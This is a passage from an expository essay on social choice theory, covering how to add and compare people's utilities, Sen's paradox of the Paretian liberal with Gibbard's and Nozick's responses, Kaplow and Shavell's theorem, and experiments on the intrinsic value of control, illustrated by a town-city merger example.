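A case with two people shows why these conditions lead to adding utilities. Suppose Ann has a utility of 8 and Bob 3 under one option, and Ann has 5 and Bob 6 under another, so both totals are 11. Since the zero point of each person's scale carries no information, we can subtract 5 from Ann's utilities and 3 from Bob's, which leaves (3, 0) and (0, 3). These differ only in who has the 3, so by anonymity they are equally good, and so are the original options. The same argument works for any two options with equal totals. If one total is larger, we lower somebody's utility in that option until the totals match. The lowered version is then as good as the other option and, by strong Pareto,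 worse than the original, so the original is better than the other option. For larger groups, we can make the changes two people at a time.

This argument doesn't use gambles, so it avoids Sen and Weymark's complaint that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities may not measure well-being. But subtracting different amounts from Ann's and Bob's utilities discards the fact that (5, 6) is more equal than (8, 3). The theorem shows that the sum is the right anonymous rule for someone who can compare people's gains and losses but can't tell who is worse off. Harsanyi himself finds it hard to see why anybody would accept comparisons of gains and losses but reject comparisons of who is worse off. An egalitarian can reasonably say that we often find it easier to tell who is worse off than to compare gains and losses.

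If we can compare only utility levels, we have to choose a position in the ranking from worst off to best off and follow whoever occupies it. Following the worst-off person, a rule called maximin, means rejecting the uncompensated merger because the lowest utility would fall from 50 to 40, while following the person in the middle means accepting it because the middle utility would rise from 50 to 52. Neither rule considers the size of gains and losses, so maximin would still reject the merger if it lowered each town resident's utility by 0.1 and raised each city resident's by 40.

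Even if we can compare both levels and differences of utility, we have less choice of rule than we might expect. Roberts imagines someone who thinks (8, 14) is exactly as good as (10, 10), so a gain of 4 for one person makes up for a loss of 2 to the other. Under the invariance condition, she must also accept (6, 18) as equally good, because it doubles every distance from 10, so she can't become more worried about inequality as it grows. The condition also excludes the square-root rule, which treats (100, 0) and (25, 25) as equally good. Adding 100 to every utility gives (200, 100) and (125, 125), and the rule then favours the unequal option, by about 24.1 to 22.4. The square-root rule therefore requires a meaningful zero as well as a common unit.

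Marchant, in *Utilitarianism without individual utilities*, traces part of the trouble to an ambiguity that Michael Morreau and John Weymark discussed. Doubling the numbers might reflect a smaller unit of measurement or a real change in people's lives. In the first case, the ranking shouldn't change. In the second, someone might reasonably accept a small sacrifice by one person for another's benefit but object when both are twice as large. An invariance condition requires the ranking to stay the same in both cases, so it can exclude a moral view even though it appears to concern only measurement.

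### Imagining another person's life

These theorems show how to use a common unit of utility once we have one. Caradonna and Raines quote Arrow on adding up utilities: "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add."

Harsanyi's impartial observer compares lives by imagining herself in other people's places. Harsanyi tries to give these comparisons a factual basis with an "extended utility function", V. People have different tastes because of their genes, education and experience. He argues that if we listed all such causes, we could use V to calculate how much utility any kind of person would get from any set of circumstances. To judge the merger, we would estimate the change in V for a farmer who loves her town when the town loses its council, and for a city commuter who gets a better bus. Harsanyi accepts that we know little about V and will make significant errors,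 especially about people whose backgrounds differ greatly from ours.

V also doesn't solve the observer's original problem, because people's choices don't show how large one person's gains are relative to another's. We could use other evidence, such as how people sleep or whether they cry, but then we need a reason to think that the same symptoms indicate the same loss in everyone.

d'Aspremont adds that each observer makes these comparisons from her own point of view. A councillor from the city and one from the town may both imagine trading places as carefully as they can and still disagree. If we try to combine their rankings, Arrow's problem returns. The economist Elisha Pazner showed that conditions like Arrow's would make one of the observers a dictator.

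An older method counts the smallest differences that each person can detect. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected with an example of two voters choosing between two candidates. To measure how strongly the voters feel, we also ask them to rank 98 people who aren't standing. One voter is so discerning that she ranks all 98 between her favourite and the rival. The other cares about a single issue and sorts everyone into "for" and "against". The first voter detects 99 steps between the candidates and the second detects one, but the second may well care more about who wins. As d'Aspremont reports, Ng has replied that people's thresholds for various feelings are similar. That would help more with feelings such as pain than with political opinions.

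### A scale from 0 to 1

Relative utilitarianism avoids these psychological questions. It sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, uses their choices between gambles to place the other options in between, and adds up the results across people. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens showed that no other rule satisfies their set of axioms, according to *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020).

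If independence and merger are the only options, each person gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other. The merger wins by 9,000 to 1,000, as it would in a majority vote.

Now add a third option, direct rule by the regional government, which everyone considers the worst. Suppose each city resident is indifferent between independence for the town and a gamble with a 95% chance of merger and a 5% chance of direct rule. Suppose also that each town resident is indifferent between merger and a gamble with equal chances of independence and direct rule.

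| Option | Each city resident | Each town resident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.95 | 1 | 9,550 |
| Merger | 1 | 0.5 | 9,500 |
| Direct rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Independence now wins, although nobody wants direct rule and nobody has changed their mind about the merger. The town could get its way by putting a terrible idea on the agenda. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, note that Arrow called this way of adding utilities "extremely unsatisfactory" because options that nobody would choose can affect the result. They measure each person's range only over options that are Pareto efficient, meaning that no other option would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. This excludes direct rule, so the merger wins whether or not direct rule is on the agenda. But a new option that some people like best would be efficient, and could still reverse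 the result between the other two.

The verdict can also change when the list of options stays the same. In an example from *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), one person gives options A, B and C scores of 1, 0 and 0, and another gives them 1/3, 1 and 0. A beats B by 4/3 to 1. If the first person's score for B rises to 1/2, B beats A by 3/2 to 4/3, even though both people still rank A and B as they did before.

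Peitler and Schlag argue that we sometimes ought to consider options beyond the ones we are choosing between. In an example they take from David Pearce, four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each under one plan and 1,000 under another. These four prefer the first plan, but only the second would cure a fifth child's fatal illness. To see how little the extra toy matters, we can imagine further options in which one of the four dies instead. On a scale from death to the best outcome, one toy is worth almost nothing, so the second plan wins.

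Peitler and Schlag propose two versions of the 0-to-1 rule. In one, each person's scale covers only the options on the menu, which satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives but makes the ranking depend on the menu. In the other, the scale covers every option possible in the setting, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives but keeps the ranking the same whatever is on the menu. The kindergarten case is a strong reason to prefer the second version, because with only the two plans on the menu, the first favours the extra toys by 4 to 1. But the second version requires somebody to decide which options count as possible. If we include a famine in the merger case, the stakes of municipal government shrink on everyone's scale, probably by different amounts.

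Both versions also give everyone the same range, whether the decision is a matter of life and death for them or a minor inconvenience. Marchant shows that relative utilitarianism follows from a condition about two people with opposed preferences, together with more standard axioms. If Ann's best option is Bob's worst and vice versa, a rule must select both options or neither. This principle is attractive for a vote, since nobody gains influence by claiming to care more, but it is much less plausible as a way of finding out who would gain more.

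### Money

Economists often measure a gain by what a person would pay for it. Like the Kaldor-Hicks test, this gives more weight to the rich, who would pay more for the same increase in utility because an extra dollar usually adds less to theirs.

Peitler and Schlag compare the money total with a 0-to-1 total for a company that sells to students and adults. If the company can charge them different prices, students pay $20 and adults pay $35. If it must charge one price, everyone pays $30. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they did pay.

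| Pricing | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Money total | Students, 0 to 1 | Adults, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Single price | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

The money total is higher with a single price. If the two groups are equally large, the 0-to-1 total is higher with separate prices, because a single price takes away a larger share of the students' possible benefit than it adds to the adults'. The adults could pay the students enough to leave both groups better off with a single price, but in practice they rarely would. The 0-to-1 total removes the advantage of having more money to spend, but it does so by assuming that the best possible price is worth as much to an average student as to an average adult. Neither total measures how much the product improves anyone's life.

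### One shared unit, or several

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, ask what money would have to be like to serve as a proper common unit, and whether anything else could do the same job. They count a set of utilities as comparable when some change to the situation can act as a measuring stick for everyone. Adding t units of the change must raise each person's utility by exactly t, whatever the starting point:

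uᵢ(x with t more units) = uᵢ(x) + t, for every person i.

The unit could be an ordinary good. If each person's utility is the number of kilos of rice they have plus some function of their other possessions, another kilo of rice always adds 1. The unit could also be more abstract, such as a shift in probabilities. We can describe either change without mentioning anyone's preferences, so it gives us something outside people's minds to measure against.

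Caradonna and Raines then prove that a planner who ranks options using such utilities must add them if the ranking satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, and uses no information beyond comparisons of gains and losses. The proof closely follows d'Aspremont and Gevers, who assumed a common unit. The new result applies only where a common unit exists.

A common unit has to be something that raises everyone's utility, so there is none if every possible change makes somebody worse off. If only the location of the boundary could vary, then, the city and the town would have no common unit. They might have one if we could also vary something they both want, such as clean air.

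More often, several units qualify. Suppose two business partners must choose between $50,000 each for certain and a coin toss that gives them either $100,000 each or nothing. Each partner's utility scale runs from 0 for nothing to 1 for $100,000, so the coin toss is worth 0.5 to both. The cautious partner gives $50,000 a utility of 0.9. The other urgently needs $100,000 to pay off a debt and gives $50,000 a utility of only 0.2.

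We could use a shift in probability from getting nothing to getting $100,000 as our unit. Each percentage point shifted adds 0.01 to each partner's utility, so we add their 0-to-1 utilities, as a relative utilitarian would. The certain $50,000 then has a total utility of 1.1, compared with 1 for the alternative.

We could instead use a shift in probability from nothing to $50,000 as the unit. This also benefits both partners, but a full unit, from certainly nothing to certainly $50,000, adds 0.9 to one partner's original utility and 0.2 to the other's. We divide their utilities by 0.9 and 0.2 respectively to make the unit worth the same to both. The coin toss now wins, with a score of about 0.56 + 2.5 = 3.06 against 1 + 1 = 2 for the certain $50,000. This is a weighted sum like the one in Harsanyi's theorem, and the choice of unit determines the weights.

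A third unit is an equal proportional increase in every chance of getting some money. Increasing these chances by 10% raises both partners' 0-to-1 utilities by 10%, so the logarithms of those utilities are comparable. Adding the logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the utilities, a rule named after the mathematician John Nash. The coin toss again ranks first, with a product of 0.25 against 0.18.

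Caradonna and Raines show that for groups with sufficiently varied preferences over gambles, every shared unit leads to one of these three kinds of rule or a combination of them. This rules out a great many arbitrary scales. But the partners still disagree about whether to toss the coin, and each can cite a legitimate unit. Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing between units requires further economic or moral considerations, and they don't claim that comparable utilities measure what people feel.

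Their theory is more useful for criticising totals that have no common unit. They compare two tax reforms that raise the same revenue from three households, one with twice the income of each of the others. A common way to express utility in dollars is as the income a household would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is now. The first reform reduces the sum of these amounts by about 1.55 and the second by about 1.31, so the second looks better. But these dollar figures have no common unit. The same households' utilities can be rescaled to have one, which is a proportional increase in everything a household consumes. In that unit, the first reform reduces the sum by about 0.65 and the second by about 0.88, so the first looks better. The new unit has moral implications too, since it counts a 1% increase in consumption equally for rich and poor.

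We may not always need to settle on one unit. Sen pointed out that we can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if we can't compare their utilities exactly. He proposed ranking two options only when every scale we consider reasonable gives the same answer. The uncompensated merger raises the total as long as one unit on the town's scale is worth less than 1.8 units on the city's. Someone who is sure that a town unit is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 city units can support the merger without choosing a number, but someone who thinks it might be worth 2 can't rank the options. With compensation, everyone ends up better off by their own standards, so the total rises on any scale.

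## Do rights conflict with what everyone prefers?

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved that letting people decide their own private matters conflicts with the Pareto principle. This principle requires us to follow unanimous preferences, and it looks like the least controversial part of the sum rule.

### One book and two readers

Two people, Prude and Lewd, have a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a sexually explicit novel. Prude would like no one to read it, but if someone must, he would rather suffer it himself than let Lewd have it. Lewd would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy making Prude read it even more. From best to worst, they rank the options as follows:

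- Lewd: Prude reads, Lewd reads, no one reads.
- Prude: no one reads, Prude reads, Lewd reads.

Suppose each of them has the final say when the choice is between reading the book himself and leaving it unread. Three judgements follow.

1. Prude would rather leave the book unread than read it, so "no one reads" is socially better than "Prude reads".
2. Lewd would rather read the book than leave it unread, so "Lewd reads" is socially better than "no one reads".
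3. Both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle "Prude reads" is socially better.

These judgements form a circle in which every option is worse than another. If we give the book to Lewd, both men would rather Prude had it. If we choose either of the other options, we overrule someone about his own reading.

Sen's theorem is that no method of social choice can work for all possible preferences, respect the Pareto principle, and give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options each. The book example covers pairs that share one option. If both people have the final say over the same pair, a contradiction arises whenever they disagree about it. For pairs with no option in common, Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, gives an example from Julian Blau. One person decides between x and y, and the other between z and w. From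 best to worst, the first ranks the options w, x, y, z, and the second ranks them y, z, w, x. Their rights place x above y and z above w, but both prefer y to z and w to x, so the ranking is again circular. These are the only three cases, so the proof is complete.

Now suppose we can measure the strength of the two men's preferences on a common scale.

| Option | Lewd | Prude | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
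| Prude reads | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Lewd reads | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| No one reads | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The sum rule has Prude read the book. It also ranks "no one reads" above "Lewd reads", so it overrules both men about their own reading. With other numbers it might overrule only one. If Lewd's utilities were 10, 9 and 8, the book would stay unread, as Prude wishes. If each man decided for himself, Lewd would read the book, but the sum rule can never rank that outcome first, because both men prefer "Prude reads". Since the sum rule always satisfies the Pareto principle and never ranks options in a circle, it must override someone's private choice in some cases.

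A utilitarian who measures utility by happiness can reply that Prude may be wrong about what would make him happy. This is a fair reply to the example, but both men could in fact be happier with Prude reading than with Lewd reading. In that case, a sum of happiness can't rank Lewd's reading first either.

### Two bedrooms

The book is an awkward test of privacy because there is only one copy. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out that at most one of the two people can read it, so their private spheres are not independent. The philosopher Allan Gibbard has an example without this problem, in which two people each choose the colour of their own bedroom walls. Let's call them Ann and Bob and add some utilities to the example.

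| Ann's walls | Bob's walls | Ann | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Yellow | White | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| White | Yellow | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Yellow | Yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Ann prefers white walls in her bedroom whatever Bob does, and Bob prefers yellow walls in his whatever Ann does. But Ann cares even more about Bob's room being white, and Bob cares even more about Ann's being yellow. If both choose freely, Ann paints her room white, Bob paints his yellow, and total utility is 6, the lowest possible. Both would rather swap colours, and the sum rule selects that swap, so each gets a bedroom in a colour they dislike.

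The example also works if Ann and Bob are replaced by groups. If the town and the city each care more about what the other teaches its children than about their own curriculum, leaving each council in charge of its own schools can produce a result when both would prefer a different one.

Few people care this much about a neighbour's walls, but many care about their neighbours' religion or sex lives. Some theories of freedom also can't rely on neighbours being tolerant. The philosopher Philip Pettit, for example, defends a republican account of freedom, on which a person is free only if she is not at anyone else's mercy. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, argues that this account faces a version of Sen's theorem, and that republicans can't easily escape it by assuming that people lack the troublesome preferences. This seems right, since someone whose privacy depends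 on her neighbours not minding is still at their mercy.

### Two gardens

People who care only about their own affairs can run into a similar conflict if they disagree about the future. Suppose Ann can plant a crop in her own garden that would raise her utility by 1 unit in a wet summer and lower it by 1.5 in a dry one. She thinks a wet summer is 70% likely, so she expects to gain 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25. Bob can plant a crop in his own garden that would raise his utility by 1 unit in a dry summer and lower it by 1.5 in a wet one. He thinks a dry summer is 70% likely, so he also expects to gain 0.25. Neither cares what the other plants.

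A council that adds up expected utilities has to choose its own probability of a wet summer. It will approve of Ann's crop only if that probability is at least 60%, and of Bob's only if the probability is at most 40%. No probability meets both conditions, so the council will rank at least one of their plans below leaving the garden empty. It could instead judge each crop using that gardener's own probability, but then its ranking would not reflect one consistent view of the weather.

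Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, extends this problem to people who are unsure about the probabilities but find some more plausible than others. He assumes that each person cares about some differences that don't matter to anyone else. He then requires a planner to follow a person's preference whenever nobody else is affected, and to follow unanimous preferences between outcomes that involve no uncertainty. The planner can then give everyone some weight only if at least one set of probabilities is among the most plausible for everyone. Even if Ann's most plausible probability of a wet summer is 50% and Bob's is 51%, the planner has to ignore one of them completely.

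### When rights conflict with each other

Gibbard also proved that rights over private matters can conflict with one another even without the Pareto principle. Suppose a conformist and a nonconformist each own a white shirt and a blue one. The conformist wants them both to wear the same colour, and the nonconformist wants them to wear different colours. Each has the final say between any two situations that differ only in the colour of their own shirt.

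If both wear white, the nonconformist can insist on blue. The conformist can then insist on blue too, the nonconformist can insist on white, and the conformist can follow, which brings them back to where they started. Each combination is one that either the conformist or the nonconformist has a right to reject, so society can't choose any of them. Suzumura shows that a system of rights avoids this problem, whatever people prefer, exactly when it contains no such loop.

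Sen's theorem doesn't depend on the loop, because it needs only one pair of options per person. Gibbard suggested another way to avoid the loop, by protecting only preferences that don't depend on what others do. Ann's preference for white walls qualifies, but the conformist's preference for a blue shirt doesn't. Rights of this kind never conflict with each other, but they still conflict with the Pareto principle, as the bedroom example shows.

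### Trading rights away

Gibbard resolves this remaining conflict by letting people waive their rights when using them would leave them worse off. Prude has a right to leave the book unread. But if he uses it, Lewd can exercise his own right to read the book, which Prude likes even less than reading it himself. So Prude does better to waive his right. This removes the circle, and Prude reads the book, which is also the outcome the sum rule selects.

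Gibbard appeals to a libertarian tradition that lets people trade their rights as freely as they exercise them. If Ann and Bob signed a contract to swap colours, a defender of rights would seem to have little to object to. But Gibbard's rule requires only hypothetical consent. If, according to their rankings, they would do well to give up their rights, the rule treats them as having done so, even without a contract. Suzumura finds it hard to accept that society should assign people bedroom colours that they would dislike no matter what anyone else did.

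An actual contract would also be hard to enforce. Once Bob has painted his room white, Ann would like to repaint hers, and Prude would like to leave the book closed and claim he had finished it. Someone would have to inspect Ann's bedroom and test Prude on the plot. Both might agree to this too, but a society that routinely made such checks would not be a good example of respect for private rights.

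Gibbard's solution also fails under a small change. His rule has people waive a right if using it could leave them no better off. The economist Jerry Kelly proposed that they should waive it only if they could end up worse off, which sounds more reasonable. Suppose the conformist cares only about whether the shirts match. If he changes shirts to match the nonconformist, she may change too, and the shirts still won't match. Since he would be no better off, he waives his right under Gibbard's rule. He keeps it under Kelly's because he would be no worse off either. The nonconformist keeps hers for the same reason, and the loop returns. Suzumura proves that no method can respect Kelly's version for all preferences.

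### Preferences that people don't want to count

Sen favored limiting the Pareto principle. He distinguished having a preference from wanting it to count in a social decision. Prude may prefer reading the book himself to letting Lewd read it, but think that what Lewd reads is none of his business. If he asks us to disregard that preference, the preference for giving Prude the book no longer counts as unanimous, and Lewd gets it.

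Sen called someone a liberal if he wants his preferences to count only where they are compatible with what other people want in their own protected matters. He proved that one liberal is enough to remove the conflict, provided the rights don't already conflict with each other. One is enough because a single person can prevent unanimity. This solution respects both men's decisions, but it depends on at least one of them being a liberal in this sense. If Prude and Lewd both insist that all their preferences count, we still have to overrule someone or refuse them something they both want.

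Suzumura instead compares how well off people are. He lets a person use a right only if the worst-off person would be better off under the option they insist on than under the one they reject. This removes the contradiction, but it can leave very little of the rights. With the utilities above, the worst-off person has a utility of 6 if Prude reads the book and 0 under each of the other options. Neither man can therefore use his right, and Prude has to read the book.

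### Rights as permitted choices

Nozick thought the mistake was to put rights into a social ranking. He saw rights as side constraints, and held that people first fix some features of the world by exercising their rights. A social ranking then applies to whatever remains open. If Nozick has a right to choose between living in Massachusetts and living in New York, society should not rank the two. If Lewd picks up the book and Prude lets him read it, their choices have settled who reads it, so society has nothing left to rank.

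Peter Gärdenfors and Robert Sugden developed this idea using game theory, as did Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Suzumura. A game form lists the players, the actions open to each, and the outcome of every combination of actions, but not the players' preferences. On this account, a right consists of permitted choices for its holder, restrictions on what others may do, or both. For example, a host may decide whether to invite someone, and the guest may accept or decline but may not force the host at gunpoint to invite them.

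Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura use the shirt example to argue that this matches our idea of a right better than Sen's definition does. Suppose the conformist and the nonconformist get dressed without knowing what the other will wear. Each avoids the shirt that could lead to his worst outcome, so the conformist wears blue and the nonconformist wears white. The conformist would rather have worn white too. If he has the final say between these two outcomes, Sen's definition implies that his right was violated, even though he chose his own shirt and simply guessed wrong.

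Sen's definition can also give people too much power. If the conformist has the final say over his shirt both when the other person wears white and when she wears blue, then society must never choose an outcome in which their shirts differ. Nobody could guarantee him that without controlling what she wears.

Some rights also apply whatever the right-holder prefers. If the police need a warrant to arrest a man, they still need one when he hopes to be arrested for the publicity. Sen objects that people can have rights over matters they can't control directly, such as a Hindu's right to a Hindu cremation. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura accept this and reply that someone else can make the choice on the dead man's behalf.

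On the game-form account, Gibbard's loop is harmless, since any combination of shirts respects both people's rights as long as each chose their own. *Rights and Social Choice* (1987) goes further and argues that Sen's theorem reveals no conflict between libertarianism and the Pareto principle, and that such results depend on a mistaken idea of rights or on overly strong conditions for social choice.

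Sen replied that the conflict returns as soon as we ask what people will do with their rights. For example, if Ann and Bob are each only permitted to paint their own bedroom walls, they will still produce a result when both would prefer a different one. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura don't dispute this, and believe the conflict with the Pareto principle persists under virtually every plausible concept of individual rights.

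Sen's reply seems correct, but it matters less if we separate ranking outcomes from deciding who may bring them about. We can agree that the swap would be better for both Ann and Bob and still deny that a council may order it. The legal scholar Daniel Farber describes the underlying disagreement as whether to give people what they choose for themselves or what they would have chosen. If Ann and Bob could have made a deal and didn't, neither has much of a complaint against a council that left them alone. A council would need some authority to repaint their rooms, and their shared preference for the result does not obviously provide it.

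### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell drew the opposite conclusion from Sen's. They kept the Pareto principle and argued that we should reject every principle of fairness that conflicts with it. They proved that any continuous method of ranking options that gives weight to something besides people's utilities will sometimes rank one option above another even though everyone prefers the second. Continuity means that a tiny change in what people have can't cause a sudden jump in an option's score.

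1. If a method gives weight to something besides utility, it must rank some option A above some option B even though everyone has the same utility in both.
2. Add a little of something that everyone likes, such as money, to option B. Everyone now prefers the improved B to A.
3. By continuity, a small enough addition raises B's score by less than the gap between A and B.
4. The method therefore still ranks A above the improved B, against everyone's preference.

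We can apply this to the compensated merger, which leaves everyone at 50.8 whether the town votes for it or the city imposes it. Suppose a critic scores each option by its total utility and adds 100 points if the town voted for it. The voted merger scores 508,100. If the city imposes the merger but finds enough extra money to bring everyone to 50.805, it scores 508,050. The critic has to prefer the voted merger, although all 10,000 people are better off with the imposed one and prefer it, even counting how they feel about being overruled.

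Kaplow and Shavell's result makes welfarism harder to reject. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's argument for it relied on Pareto indifference, which someone who values the vote for its own sake could give up without losing much. Kaplow and Shavell show that anyone who gives up Pareto indifference but keeps continuity must also give up the ordinary Pareto principle. According to Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), they thought this should trouble anyone who believes in fairness and also cares about people's well-being.

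A critic could accept the result. If the vote has any value of its own, it is presumably worth a small sacrifice, and 0.005 units each is very small. This position is coherent, but the critic then has to explain why people should make a sacrifice that none of them wants to make.

Chang defends fairness without accepting this consequence. He proposes that we give priority to the Pareto principle, so that if everyone prefers an option, we choose it. Fairness then matters only when people disagree, so it always protects someone's interests. On this view, the town's vote could count against the uncompensated merger but not against a merger that everyone preferred.

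Chang's proposal violates continuity. When everyone's utility is exactly 50.8 under either option, the vote can settle the matter, but if the losing option gave everyone even slightly more, it would rank higher. This drawback seems acceptable, since many people already believe that some considerations take priority over others.

A simple version of the proposal has a worse problem. Suppose we follow unanimous preferences first, then prefer options the town voted for, and use the total only to decide what is left. Compare three mergers:

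| Merger | Did the town vote for it? | Each city resident | Each town resident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 50.8 | 50.8 | 508,000 |
| B | No | 50.805 | 50.805 | 508,050 |
| C | No | 51 | 50.7 | 509,700 |

B beats A because everyone prefers it. People disagree about A and C, and A beats C because the town voted for A. They also disagree about B and C, and C beats B because it has the higher total utility. The three rankings therefore form a cycle.

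Chang's own formulas avoid such circles and rank all the options, but they violate both independence and continuity. He argues that these conditions are too strict because they rule out plausible moral theories, including ones that let people trade away their rights. Gibbard's solution similarly depends on other options, since whether Prude should waive his right to leave the book unread depends on whether Lewd could read it instead.

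The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden, with Chang, also argued that the theorem leaves more room for fairness than Kaplow and Shavell suggest. The proof compares options while holding everyone's preferences fixed, so it doesn't prevent us from using fairness to decide how to measure and weigh people's positions.

Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing 20 loaves and 20 bottles of wine, so an equal share is 10 of each. If Ann considers what she gets just as good as 8 loaves and 8 bottles, her score is 0.8. We score Bob the same way and choose the division with the highest minimum score. This method is continuous and never goes against a unanimous preference, because a person's score rises whenever they get something they prefer. But the scores don't measure how much happiness each person gets from the goods, so if Bob enjoys everything half as much as Ann does, he gets no extra bread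 to make up for it.

This is a good defence of fairness in dividing resources, but it does not support the view that the town's vote matters for its own sake. If everyone is indifferent between the voted merger and the imposed one, each person's score is the same in both, so the method ranks them equally.

### More freedom for everyone

A more recent paper, *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2026), finds a more positive connection between freedom and the Pareto principle. It compares mechanisms, which are procedures that select an outcome based on the preferences people report. A person's menu is the set of outcomes she could bring about by changing her report while everyone else's stayed the same. A mechanism gives her at least as much freedom as another if, whatever the other people report, her menu under the first includes everything on her menu under the second.

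Basteck and Lojkine prove that one mechanism is better than another for everyone exactly when it gives everyone more freedom. "Better for everyone" means that nobody is ever worse off, whatever people's preferences are, and that somebody is sometimes better off. Likewise, "more freedom" means at least as much for everyone and more for someone. The result needs two conditions:

- Honesty is always best under both mechanisms, so nobody can ever gain by misreporting her preferences.
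- Any outcome that makes a difference to a person could be her single favourite, given some preferences she might have.

If honesty is best, a person who reports truthfully gets her favourite outcome from her menu, so a larger menu can't make her worse off. To prove the converse, suppose the new mechanism removes an outcome from her menu. By the second condition, that outcome could be her favourite. The old mechanism would then give it to her and the new one wouldn't, so the new mechanism isn't always at least as good for her.

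The second condition excludes cases like that of a café customer who might prefer tea or coffee but never water. Offering her tea or coffee is better for her than offering only water, but it doesn't give her more freedom in this sense because water is no longer on the menu.

If the rule is that the town always stays independent, no resident has any influence over the merger. If the rule is instead that the merger goes ahead when none of the 10,000 residents objects, each resident can choose between merger and independence whenever nobody else objects. The second rule therefore gives everyone more freedom and never leaves anyone worse off.

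The theorem doesn't help us choose between permanent independence and a joint majority vote. If 9,000 city residents vote for the merger in a joint vote, a town resident's menu contains only merger. Under permanent independence it contains only independence, so neither menu includes the other. Basteck and Lojkine also point out that dictatorship maximises freedom in their sense, because no other mechanism can give everyone, including the dictator, more freedom. They therefore propose comparing freedom between individuals by counting the outcomes on their menus.

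Their result does not contradict Sen's, because they compare mechanisms across all the preferences people might have, while Sen's circle arises from particular preferences. Requiring honesty also makes it harder to improve on free choice in the bedroom example. Assume that everyone always prefers one colour for their own walls whatever the other person does, so honesty is best when both choose freely. Suppose a mechanism swaps Ann's and Bob's colours when they report the preferences in the table. A different Bob might like white walls for himself and want above all for Ann to have yellow ones. He could get exactly that by reporting the first Bob's preferences, so a mechanism that makes honesty best must also give it to him when he tells the truth. The mechanism would therefore help Ann when she faces the first Bob, but it would leave her with yellow walls when she faces the second, although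 free choice would have made both rooms white, her favourite outcome.

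## Can the value of self-rule be counted inside the sum?

A utilitarian can answer the town's residents and still decide by the sum. If they would hate being overruled, that is a loss of utility, and a council that left it out has added wrongly. Suppose the 8,000-unit gain from the uncompensated merger counted taxes and services but not the loss of the town's own government. If that loss lowers each of the 1,000 residents' utility by another 8 units, the merger leaves the total unchanged, and at 9 units each it lowers the total by 1,000.

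In an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi added a value of this kind to the sum. He objected that traditional utilitarianism makes it hard to justify reading a book for fun when we could be helping the poor, so he gave free choice a "procedural utility" V, on top of the utility of its outcome. If the best outcome is worth W* and another is worth W**, we may choose the second as long as W** + V is at least W*. Suppose total utility is 508,000 with a merger and 500,000 with independence. A town that is free to accept or refuse the merger may then refuse it if V is at least 8,000.

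But this permits the town to refuse without requiring the city to leave the decision to the town, and the city's freedom to choose presumably has some procedural utility too. The reply also depends on how much people care about control, which is partly an empirical question.

### What people will pay for control

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Bartling, Fehr and Herz measured the value of control in an experiment. One participant, the principal, could keep the right to run a risky project or delegate it to another participant, the agent. Whoever held the right chose the project and paid for effort, and each unit of effort added a percentage point to the chance of success. The principal also stated the minimum effort she would require from the agent in order to delegate. At that level, keeping control and delegating should have been equally attractive to her.

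Later, the principal put a price on two lotteries. Without her knowing it, one had the same chances and payoffs as keeping control, and the other had the same chances and payoffs as delegating at her stated minimum. *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) gives an example in which the control lottery pays 195 or 75 points with equal chances, and the delegation lottery pays 190 points with a 40% chance and 100 otherwise. Suppose she values the first at 140 points and the second at 160. She had found keeping control and delegating equally good, so control itself must have been worth 20 points to her. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of their Swiss participants valued decision rights beyond what they could earn with them.

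Ferreira and colleagues found the same in France and Japan, and tried to find out why. In one version of their experiment, a computer program replaced the agent, so a principal who kept control could not be avoiding another person's interference or enjoying power over anyone. In another version, the program decided for a passive person. The only motive with a significant effect was self-reliance, the desire to carry out one's own decision. But they report that Neri and Rommeswinkel, using a different design, found that people did value independence from others.

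In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) asked people to bet on either themselves or a partner answering a quiz question correctly. Overconfidence could explain why someone bets on herself, so they also asked participants how likely they thought each answer was to be right. Given these beliefs, people who cared only about expected earnings would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. Participants did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

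These experiments are good evidence that people value control for its own sake, but weaker evidence about towns. A person who bets on her own quiz answer carries out her own decision, whereas one voter among 1,000 hardly ever does. The disagreement about motives therefore matters here. A town council gives people little of what they want if they mainly want self-reliance, but it may give them much more if they mainly want independence from outsiders.

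### When places lose control

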